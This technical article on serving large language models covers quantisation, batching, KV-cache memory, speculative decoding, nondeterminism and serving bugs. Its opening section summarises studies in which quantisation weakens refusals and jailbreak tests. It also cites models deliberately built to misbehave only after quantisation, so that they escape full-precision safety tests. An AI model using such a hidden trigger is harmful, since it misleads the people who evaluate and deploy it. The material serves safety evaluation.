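Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and usually test the full-precision version, but people who run models on their own computers often use a 4-bit copy that somebody else made.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points even though text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. Refusals changed by less than 3 points in copies that used the popular program llama.cpp's formats with about 5 to 8 bits. The quality measure compares a model's wording with reference texts, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could still solve hard problems.

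In Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the direction of the change depended on the model. One test supplied the first few words of a harmful answer and measured how often the model went on with it. Another used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant answers at 4 bits, in percentage points:

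| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer already begun | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant. Based on human labels, the first was +19.4, with a wide margin of error. Llama's refusal rate also rose 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the model had not simply become safer. No 8-bit copy changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, and neither did copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format.

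Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Shuffled rounding errors and random noise changed the models' behaviour in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. With half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its predictions of ordinary text barely changed. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which could explain why studies of different 4-bit copies disagree.

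Rounding the cache can affect refusals too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that with a 4-bit cache, Qwen 2.5 7B stopped refusing 91–100% of the harmful requests it had refused before. For Mistral 7B, the figure was 1.5–13.8%. The paper attributes this difference to refusal depending mainly on the first layer in Qwen but on 12 layers in Mistral. Adding up to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text did not make the problem steadily worse for either model.

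An attacker can also exploit rounding. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once a user quantises them, so a safety test of the full-precision model would not catch the misbehaviour.

All of these refusal tests used small models. Large 4-bit models have good accuracy, but that doesn't show that their refusals hold up equally well. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and, where it doesn't, testing each 4-bit copy against its original. A developer that releases a model in 4 bits, as DeepSeek did with V4's experts, can run its safety tests on the same weights that users download.

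## Serving one model to many users

Smaller weights make decoding faster, but a chip that serves one user still spends nearly all its time reading the weights, and its cores sit almost idle. Serving engines use this idle capacity to process other users' requests. Most of their techniques either fit more requests into the same memory or keep requests from delaying each other.

### Batches that change at every step

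Early engines such as FasterTransformer grouped requests into a batch and ran them together until the last one finished. Suppose a batch contains four answers of 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 tokens. The engine runs 1,000 decode steps, each with room for four tokens, so it could generate 4,000 tokens but generates only 1,350. New requests have to wait until the longest answer finishes, even though about two-thirds of the batch's capacity is unused.

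A system called Orca introduced continuous batching, in which the engine updates the batch after every step. Finished requests leave and waiting ones take their places, so a new request waits for one step instead of for somebody else's long answer. This gains little when all answers are about equally long, and nothing when no one is waiting. It also can't admit a request whose KV cache doesn't fit in memory. (Which requests share a batch can slightly change a model's output, too.)

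### Memory in pages

Engines used to store each request's KV cache in one continuous block of memory. They couldn't know how long an answer would be, so they reserved enough for the longest one allowed. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of OPT-13B, an early open model whose cache takes 800 KB per token. For a request that may reach 2,048 tokens, the engine reserves 1.6 GB. An A100 with 40 GB has about 12 GB left for caches, enough for seven such requests. If each used only 500 tokens and the engine reserved only that much, 30 would fit. In the systems Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held real tokens.

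Their remedy, PagedAttention, is based on how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens. A request gets a new block only when its last one is full. The engine keeps a list of where the blocks are, so they can be anywhere in memory. The only wasted space is the unfilled part of each request's last block. Requests can also share blocks, for example when a user asks for several answers to one prompt. Kwon and colleagues built vLLM around this method, which served two to four times as many requests as FasterTransformer and Orca with the same delay.

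The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) describes paging as the industry norm. Its drawback is that attention kernels must gather keys and values from scattered blocks. *vAttention* (2024) avoids this by giving each request one continuous range of virtual addresses and attaching physical memory only as needed. Once the keys and values of real tokens fill the memory, neither method helps further, and the engine has to delay requests or remove some caches and rebuild them later.

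### Reusing what the model has already read

A coding agent on its twentieth turn might send 100,000 tokens of history and 1,000 new ones. An engine that discards the cache after each turn has to process all 101,000, while one with prefix reuse keeps the cache and processes only the new tokens. The engine can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt, because each token's keys and values depend on every token before it. If a program puts the current time at the top of its prompt, the engine can reuse nothing after that point.

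The benefit depends on how much cache the chips can hold. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s with 384 agent sessions at once and found that HBM served 91% of lookups for reusable text. On B200s, which have less memory, HBM served 73% with 196 sessions, and the engine fetched nearly 20% from the server's ordinary memory. Fetching from ordinary memory is slower than using HBM and isn't worthwhile for short prompts, but for long ones it can be much faster than recomputing the cache. In one test on AMD chips, loading the cache for 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds and recomputing it took about 2.5.

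The next request also has to reach the chips that hold its cache. In a test of MiniMax M3 on GB200 chips, four groups of chips each kept their own part of the cache, and sessions often went to a group that didn't hold theirs. The engine reused cached work for 28.8% of the text, when 96% was possible. Routers now try to send each session back to the same chips, but this can put too many long sessions on some chips while others are idle.

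Prefix reuse doesn't help with a new conversation, and saving caches that are never reused wastes resources. In AMD's ATOM engine, saving a restart point every time cut throughput by 17.5% on traffic with no reuse. Saving less often avoided the loss.

### Long prompts and running answers

Continuous batching introduced a new delay, because engines at the time processed new prompts first, and each one paused the text being generated for other users. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) timed Falcon-180B, an older open model. A decode step for 32 users took about 200 milliseconds, but reading one 4,000-token prompt took about 1,150 milliseconds. With long prompts, some pauses lasted several seconds.

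Chunked prefill cuts the prompt into pieces and adds one piece to each decode step. The engine might set a budget of 512 tokens per step. With 32 answers in progress, each uses one token, which leaves 480 for the prompt, so a 4,000-token prompt takes nine steps. Prefill then uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. Under limits on the delay between tokens, Agrawal and colleagues' scheduler handled 2.6 times as many requests as vLLM for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, and up to 3.7 times as many for a 34-billion-parameter model on two.

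Setting the budget involves a tradeoff. Large pieces bring back the freezes, while small ones use the cores poorly and make the chip reread the cache for the earlier part of the prompt with every piece. In some cases, pieces of 257 tokens made prefill 32% slower than pieces of 256, because the one extra token required another tile.

Chunking also works less well on long texts. A prompt piece and the running answers can share one multiplication by the model's weights, but each request has its own KV cache, so attention needs separate kernels. A steady stream of prompt pieces can also delay the running answers. When SGLang's developers forced decode steps between prompt pieces on an agent workload, output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

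Large providers often run prefill and decode on separate pools of chips, so that neither stage interrupts the other and engineers can tune each pool for its own work. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Patel and colleagues describe set-ups with up to four prefill groups for each decode group when total output matters most. When speed for each user matters most, the set-ups use up to four decode groups for each prefill group.

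Using two pools means that every finished KV cache has to move from one to the other before the answer can start. For 8,000 tokens of Kimi K2.6, the cache is 280 MB, which takes about 6 milliseconds to move over a link of 50 GB per second. Poor software can make the transfer much slower. When the two pools divided MiniMax M3's cache differently, each transfer broke into thousands of small pieces, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.7 seconds. Bundling the pieces cut that to an eighth of a second. In an SGLang test with a shared text of 127,500 tokens, parts of the cache also landed in the wrong places, an error that a speed test would have missed. The model found only 2 of 128 hidden facts before this was fixed, and all 128 afterward.

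Separate pools suit heavy, steady traffic. With few requests, one pool often sits idle while the other works. Bursts are also hard to handle, such as when an agent starts several helper agents at once, each with a new prompt that isn't in the cache. SemiAnalysis compared two Nvidia racks and found that such bursts widened the gap in time to first token much more than the gap in generation speed.

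### Experts spread over a rack

Serving a mixture-of-experts model from separate servers also wastes memory bandwidth, because each server reads its own copy of the weights. DeepSeek's R1 has 256 experts per layer, so a server with eight chips holds 32 experts per layer on each chip. Five such servers hold five copies of the model, and at 8 bits per weight they read a total of 3.35 TB for each decode step with large batches. If the 40 chips held a single copy, they would read 0.67 TB.

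Wide expert parallelism spreads a single copy of the model over many chips, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3. In serving, this frees memory for more users' caches, and each time a chip reads an expert's weights, it uses them to process tokens from all the chips. As in training, the method works best where the links between chips are fast. Patel and colleagues compared chips in a 72-chip GB200 rack with B200s, whose fast links connect only eight chips. At 60 tokens per second for each user, a chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200.

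At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token. Higher speeds require small batches, and a small batch uses few experts. Erdil gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch of b tokens needs if each token picks a fraction 1/s of them at random:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^{b}$$

R1 picks 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so s is 32. One token uses 3% of the experts, four tokens use 12%, and 32 tokens use 64%, though Patel and colleagues measured 50–60% for 32 tokens. If each chip holds whole experts, a batch of four tokens leaves some chips with several experts to run and others with none. Slicing every expert across all the chips is then faster, despite the extra communication, because each chip gets an equal share of the work. In Patel and colleagues' tests on eight chips, keeping experts whole became better at a batch of about 32 tokens.

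### Guessing several tokens ahead

The techniques so far need requests from other users to make use of idle arithmetic capacity. Speculative decoding instead uses that capacity to speed up each answer. A small draft model, or an extra part built into the main model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass, as if reading a short prompt. Most of the time goes to reading the weights from memory, so checking four tokens takes hardly longer than writing one.

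The check can leave the main model's behaviour unchanged. It accepts each guess with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the main model gives that token and q is the probability the draft model gives it. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the main model did.

Suppose only two words are possible. The draft model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the main model gives them 30% and 70%. The check accepts "cat" half of the times it is drafted, so "cat" appears in 30% of cases. It always accepts "dog", which accounts for 40% of cases, and replaces the rejected 30% with "dog" too. The output is therefore 30% "cat" and 70% "dog", which matches the main model's probabilities exactly.

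If the main model accepts each guess with probability α, and the draft model makes γ guesses, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per pass is

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma}}{1-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.8 and four guesses, that is about 3. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models.

The gain from speculative decoding shrinks as batches grow, because other users' tokens already occupy the cores and every rejected guess wastes arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, the extra tokens can also activate more experts, whose weights the chip must then read. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) measured EAGLE-3, a common method, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On school maths problems, it was 1.93 times as fast as ordinary decoding for one request but 1.14 times for 16. The speedup from CoSpec, a method proposed in *Beyond the Target* (2026), fell from 2.3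 times with two requests to 1.2 times with 64. For coding agents in vLLM, *AgentSpec* (2026) found a speedup of more than 2.5 times for single requests but a slowdown when the maximum batch size exceeded 32.

The break-even point depends on the model, the chip and how predictable the text is. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in vLLM and found that the acceptance rate of drafted tokens varied widely, even between positions in one answer. Measured speedups fell well short of the theoretical limit, and checking the drafted tokens took most of the time.

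At high speeds per user, though, the savings can be very large. Patel and colleagues estimate that running R1 on GB300s at 150 tokens per second per user cost $2.35 per million tokens without speculative decoding and $0.11 with it. The engine can otherwise reach that speed only with very small batches. Speculative decoding yields several tokens per pass, so each pass can take longer and serve more users.

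### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI's roofline model of May 2026 shows the combined effect of these techniques. It assumes that Kimi K2.6 runs on a GB200 rack whose 72 chips together do 720 PFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and read 576 TB per second from HBM. Each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

The rack has to read 500 GB of weights for each decode step, which takes 0.868 milliseconds, or 868 for 1,000 steps. Prefill needs one more reading. Each user's KV cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer. On the arithmetic side, each user needs about 1 millisecond for prefill and 0.5 for decode. Chunked prefill lets reading and arithmetic overlap, so a batch takes as long as the slower of the two:

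$$\text{time} \approx \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

Dividing the 1,000 × B output tokens by this time gives the throughput:

| Users | Arithmetic (ms) | Reading (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 869.5 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 15 | 874 | 11,400 | 1,144 |
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 869 | 1,303.5 | 1,303.5 | 667,000 | 767 |
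| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 | 333 |

The same rack produces 580 times as much total output when it serves 869 users as when it serves one, and each user still gets two-thirds of the speed a lone user would. Beyond 869 users, the rack's arithmetic speed limits total output, so adding users only slows everyone down.

Epoch AI's article puts decode arithmetic at 0.3 milliseconds per user in one passage and 0.5 in its final formula. The table uses 0.5, but with 0.3 the ceiling would be about 770,000 tokens per second.

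Speculative decoding lets the rack reach its ceiling with fewer users, but doesn't raise the ceiling. Epoch AI assumes that it triples decode throughput at a given batch size, and that the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times because prefill doesn't benefit. If each pass yields three tokens and rejected guesses take no compute, the crossover falls from 869 users to about 217.

Real racks are much slower. Epoch AI fitted corrections to its 111 test runs (65% of the peak arithmetic rate, 30% of the bandwidth and 5 milliseconds per step). These lower its full estimate, which includes speculative decoding and treats attention separately, from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. (Another passage gives 610,000 as the starting figure.) Even 400,000 is an extrapolation, because the largest measured run used far less than a whole rack.

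The fixed delay matters most for small batches. Over 1,000 steps it adds 5 seconds, whether the rack serves one user or thousands. With all three corrections but no speculative decoding, the formula gives about 93,000 tokens per second for 869 users and 356,000 for 10,000 users. With 10,000 users, each would get about 36 tokens per second. Using the rack fully therefore takes many more users than the ideal model predicts.

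The one-user figure is also unrealistic because it is based on the rack reading every expert at every step, when a single token needs only a few. An ideal rack would therefore serve a lone user much faster than 1,150 tokens per second. In practice, the fixed delay alone limits that user to 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding, so the gap between a rack with one user and a full one is still several hundredfold.

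Longer prompts reduce the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the limit. At 25,000 tokens, that number is 130 instead of 869, because attention requires much more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that making the prompt 16 times as long, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts output from the same chips 40-fold. The estimate treats each request as new, so agents that reuse most of their text would do better.

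In many other models, reading the KV cache is the bottleneck for long texts, and adding users then doesn't lower the cost per token. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a dense model, has to read 36 GB of cache for every token it writes after a text of 100,000 tokens. On H100s at $2 an hour, those reads cost about $6 per million tokens, however many users share the weights. Kimi and DeepSeek's V3 compress the cache, which takes extra arithmetic but reduces these reads.

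### Speed for each user against total output

The table also shows why providers can't offer the highest speed and the lowest price at once. A small batch finishes each step quickly but spreads the chips' cost over fewer tokens. Patel and colleagues estimate that R1 on B200s cost about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second for each user and about $4 at 125, or seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. When Anthropic began selling a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it charged 6 to 12 times the normal price for about 2.5 times the speed. Batch size alone could explain a difference like that, without new hardware.

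A single figure for a chip's speed or cost is therefore of little use. InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark behind many of the comparisons between AMD and Nvidia, runs each system with different numbers of simultaneous users and plots tokens per second per chip against tokens per second per user, a measure called interactivity. The published curve joins each system's best results, so one point may use separate pools while the next uses speculative decoding. Which system performs better can depend on the speed each user gets, so a fair comparison has to hold that speed fixed.

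InferenceX's older tests use random text of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, with prefix reuse switched off. They measure what the chips and kernels can do but overstate the cost of serving agents. The newer test, AgentX, allows reuse. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, AgentX replaces the private text of its recorded sessions with synthetic text but keeps the lengths, shared prefixes, pauses and helper agents. The testers set the number of live sessions, and each session sends its next request only after the previous answer and the recorded pause. Every replay starts with a unique marker so that it can't reuse an earlier replay's cache.

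A draft model guesses synthetic text unusually well or badly, which would distort speculative decoding. AgentX therefore makes the engine accept guesses at the average rate measured on real coding tasks. The settings and logs are public, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat a run. But the sessions come from one company's staff, and other users' agents may send shorter texts or pause for longer.

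Interactivity leaves out the wait for the first token, so an engine can improve this number by lengthening that wait. InferenceX also reports the length of the answer divided by the total time it took. For example, if a 444-token answer, the median length in AgentX, streams at 100 tokens per second after a 5-second wait, it takes 9.4 seconds, and the user gets 47 tokens per second overall.

### Why large providers pay less per token

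vLLM and SGLang are free, and a small company can run the same version on the same chips as a large one. But the software can only fill a batch with requests that exist. As long as reading the weights is the limit, a provider with a tenth of the users on a rack pays nearly ten times as much per token. In Epoch AI's ideal model, ten users make each token 58 times as expensive as 869 do.

Filling a rack takes a lot of traffic. At 400,000 tokens per second, a rack can answer 400 requests of 1,000 tokens every second, or about 35 million a day. An organisation with 35,000 such requests a day, each streaming at 35 tokens per second, would have about a dozen running at any moment. It could rent eight chips instead of 72, but it would lose the savings from spreading experts over a rack, and a dozen requests at a time wouldn't fill eight chips either. Its traffic would also rise and fall over the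 day, while the rent stayed the same. Even Anthropic has had to cut quotas at peak hours and reward customers for using its models at other times.

Once a provider has enough traffic to fill its racks, further growth lowers its cost per token very little, because ten times the traffic needs ten times as many racks. Companies much smaller than Google or OpenAI seem able to reach that point. Patel and colleagues compared the prices of Crusoe, a cloud company that serves R1, with their own cost estimates. They estimated its profit margin at up to 45% on output tokens and 83% on input tokens, although they assumed that its chips were always busy.

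Small users can get around the problem by buying tokens from a provider that pools many customers, or by running a smaller model that needs fewer chips. If their work isn't urgent, they can also batch their own requests. A safety researcher with 10,000 test prompts, for example, can submit them all together and use a rented server almost as efficiently as a large provider would. The cost disadvantage is hardest to avoid for organisations that need quick answers from a large model but can't share it with outsiders, such as a hospital that has to keep patient records on its own machines.

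## How faster software can change a model's behaviour

Processing many users' requests together lowers the cost of each answer, but it can also change the answer. The same weights can produce different text for the same prompt, depending on which kernels run and how many other requests share the chip. Most of these differences start as tiny rounding errors, but some come from bugs in code optimised for speed, and these bugs can do far more damage.

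### Why the order of addition matters

A chip rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 8 apart, so −99,999,999 rounds back to −100,000,000.

The order in which a kernel adds numbers can depend on the amount of work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds up a row of four numbers for each request. With one request, it splits the row between two processors to keep both busy, then adds the two partial sums. With four requests, both are busy without splitting, so each row goes to a single processor, which adds it from left to right. For the row 1, 100,000,000, −100,000,000, 1, splitting gives 0 and adding from left to right gives 1, while the exact answer is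 2. In a real model, the two results usually differ only in the last few bits.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation during inference mainly to changes in batch size, rather than to the usual explanation that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical bits every time. A forward pass is also repeatable if the whole batch stays the same, but users can't control the batch. With continuous batching, its size depends on how many other requests are being sent at that moment. The amount of other users' traffic can therefore alter an answer, although their text doesn't leak into it.

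To see how much this matters, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most likely token. It still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After a split like this, the model is continuing from different text, so the answers can diverge further.

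Reasoning models have more chances to diverge because they write so much before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could change these models' accuracy as well as their wording.

### Fixing the order

A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The simplest way to do this is to use one tile size and one order of addition for every batch size. This is harder for attention over a long text, because the kernel has to split the keys among several processors to be fast. An ordinary kernel might choose the number of pieces by how busy the chip is, and so divide 1,000 keys into four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so that 1,000 keys always make three pieces of 256 and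 one of 232. With its kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same.

The new batch-invariant kernels were slow at first. With Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some work on attention. vLLM now has its own batch-invariant mode, and the slowdown can be even larger. Zhao and colleagues found that a decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds in normal mode and 88.4 in batch-invariant mode, and that total throughput fell by up to 74%. The two tests used different models and workloads, so they show that the slowdown persists but not that it has grown.

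Other methods slow the model less. CoRun keeps most of the fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch to the same size, such as 256 requests, which cuts the decode step to 32.6 milliseconds. Padding wastes most of the chip's capacity when few users are active, so the method suits large offline jobs. *LLM-42* (2026) adapts an idea from speculative decoding. It generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them in a pass with a fixed order and rolls back if they differ. It runs this check only for requests that need repeatable answers.

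DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels for V4, including two for attention. The first keeps each text on a single processor, which works well while all processors are busy. The second spreads a text over several processors for the last, partly filled round, but adds the numbers in exactly the same order as the first. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library, which isn't batch-invariant. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding negligible but gives no figure.

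In training, the order in which threads finish does matter, because processors add their partial gradients to a common total in attention's backward pass. FlashAttention-4's deterministic mode makes the processors take turns adding their gradients in a fixed order. Zadouri and colleagues report that this mode runs at up to about 85–90% of the normal speed. DeepSeek instead gives each processor its own store for partial sums, then combines the stores in a fixed order.

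A setting called "deterministic" may not cover everything an engine does. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, and counted a pair as matching only if every bit was the same. Llama 3.1 8B passed all the tests in three of four deterministic set-ups of vLLM and SGLang. Google's Gemma3-4B failed some tests of every kind in all four. The table shows how many pairs matched for Gemma, with vLLM and SGLang both using FlashAttention-3:

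| What changed between the two runs | vLLM, normal | vLLM, batch-invariant | SGLang, deterministic | Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
| Size of the prompt pieces | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Prefill or decode | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
| Reuse of a stored cache | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

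One cause was a shortcut for Gemma's layers that attend only to nearby tokens. The kernel used the length of the longest text in the batch to decide whether it needed a mask, and that decision also changed the tiles. A long request could therefore alter the result for a short one in the same batch.

Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that such choices can't affect its output. It decodes faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than normal vLLM, and so far it runs on one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. The proof covers only a fixed configuration, so a new chip or compiler version may still change the output bits. A repeatable answer can also be wrong, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

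### When training and serving disagree

In reinforcement learning, the serving engine and the training system use different kernels, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights.

Suppose two tokens both lead to a correct answer, and the training system gives each a probability of 50%. Training should favour neither, because the updates towards each cancel out. If the serving engine gives them 60% and 40%, the first token is sampled more often and gets more of the reward, so training makes it more likely even though it is no better than the second. The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's effect by the training probability divided by the serving probability. Here the factors are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which make the two tokens' overall effects equal again.

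Mixture-of-experts models make this harder. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a dense model the gaps between the two systems were small, about what 16-bit rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert, and the change carries through all later layers. A few tokens end up with very different probabilities in the two systems, and their correction factors can be large enough to destabilise training. Most methods therefore cap the factor and accept some bias.

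Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage by training Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on number puzzles for 40 steps. It solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training with a 16-bit serving engine. With an 8-bit engine and no correction, it reached only 26.4%. With importance sampling it reached 43.2%, and with another correction, which subtracts the average unwanted push at each position, it reached 46.5%. The test had only 64 puzzles with eight attempts each, so small differences between the corrections mean little, but the 20-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

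The right correction depends on the cause. When the serving engine instead kept the original weights for all 40 steps, the method that had fully repaired the 8-bit run reached only 12.2%. The best result was 32.0%. With no correction, the model ended at 0.2%, which was worse than before training.

Removing the mismatch at its source also works. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model without correcting for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. The reward stayed steady with importance sampling, and also when the serving and training systems produced bit-for-bit identical results. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes the simpler remedy of using FP16 instead of BF16 in both systems. FP16's finer steps make the two systems agree more closely, but its range is narrower.

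### A missing size check in TensorRT-LLM

Fast code produces rounding differences even when it is correct, but Shan and colleagues traced the fault that kept Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM from serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro at launch to an ordinary programming mistake.

The engine had a fused kernel for mHC, the mechanism that carries results from layer to layer. The kernel's code fixed the length of each token's list of numbers at 4,096. That was right for the smaller V4-Flash, but V4-Pro uses lists of 7,168. At first, a check in the code caught the mismatch and stopped with an error that the kernel supported only 4,096.

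Nvidia's engineers ran into the error and removed the check without adding support for the longer lists. The kernel's loads and multiplications were still built for 4,096 numbers, but with default settings on a B300, the engine now passed the kernel lists of 7,168. The engine corrupted the model's intermediate results and wrote invalid text, but didn't crash straight away.

The fault lasted more than a week. Users could avoid it by switching off the fused kernel, if they knew it was the cause. Shan and colleagues had narrowed the problem down by the ninth day after the model's launch and wrote the fix themselves, which Nvidia took a few more days to approve. A speed test can miss such a fault because it counts tokens without checking whether they are correct. Comparing the model's output on one prompt with the fused kernel on and off would probably have exposed the fault in minutes.

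### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

A fault is harder to find when most answers still look fine. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The bug with the longest history affected how the software picks the next token on Google's TPUs. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, XLA, converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs those faster. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped altogether. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

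In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the disagreement and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

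Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It then switched to an exact method, which by then was only slightly slower.

Another speed optimisation, wrongly configured on some TPU servers, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The third fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

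Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Early on, when 0.8% of requests were affected, a test of 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance of reaching only healthy servers and missing the problem.

A similar problem arose in 2026, higher up in the software. In March, Anthropic made a change to its coding tool, Claude Code, that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explains that a bug made the tool delete reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had made its choices. The weights and the serving engine worked normally throughout, and the change had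 passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests.

### What a safety test covers

A safety evaluation therefore applies to a set of weights together with the software that ran them. The result may not hold for a 4-bit copy of the weights, on another engine or chip, or on the same engine after an update.

How much this matters depends on the cause. Changes in the order of addition alter many individual answers, but there is little reason to expect them to push a model consistently towards harmful ones. In the quantisation tests, random noise changed refusals in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. Scores can still vary considerably. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models by Atıl and colleagues that found a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible outcomes across repeated runs, though two typical runs would differ by less. The batch-size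 experiments here measured wording and accuracy, not refusals, so the effect on safety scores remains largely unmeasured.

Rare behaviour is harder to catch in testing. An evaluator who asked about Feynman once would have had a 0.8% chance of seeing "New York City", and would have needed about 370 attempts for a 95% chance. A service that answered the same question a million times would give that version about 8,000 times. If the rare answer were dangerous, a single run at temperature zero would almost certainly miss it. Deterministic mode makes the test repeatable, but the test can still miss the rare answer if the public service runs in the faster mode. Deterministic serving is more useful after an incident, because investigators can reproduce a harmful answer without recreating the traffic of that moment.

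Faults like Nvidia's and Anthropic's need different checks. The most direct is to run the fast code and a slow, simple version on the same inputs and compare the token probabilities. This is much more sensitive than a benchmark score, because a model can recover from a bad token and still get the answer right. The inputs need to cover many batch sizes and text lengths, since Anthropic's bug appeared only at some of them. Kernels written by AI agents need the same range of inputs, because faulty ones can pass weak tests.

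Comparing code before release wouldn't have caught the misrouted requests, because the fault lay in which server received them. Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and checks new software for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) and criticised Anthropic for relying on more evaluations.

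## AI systems that write and tune the software

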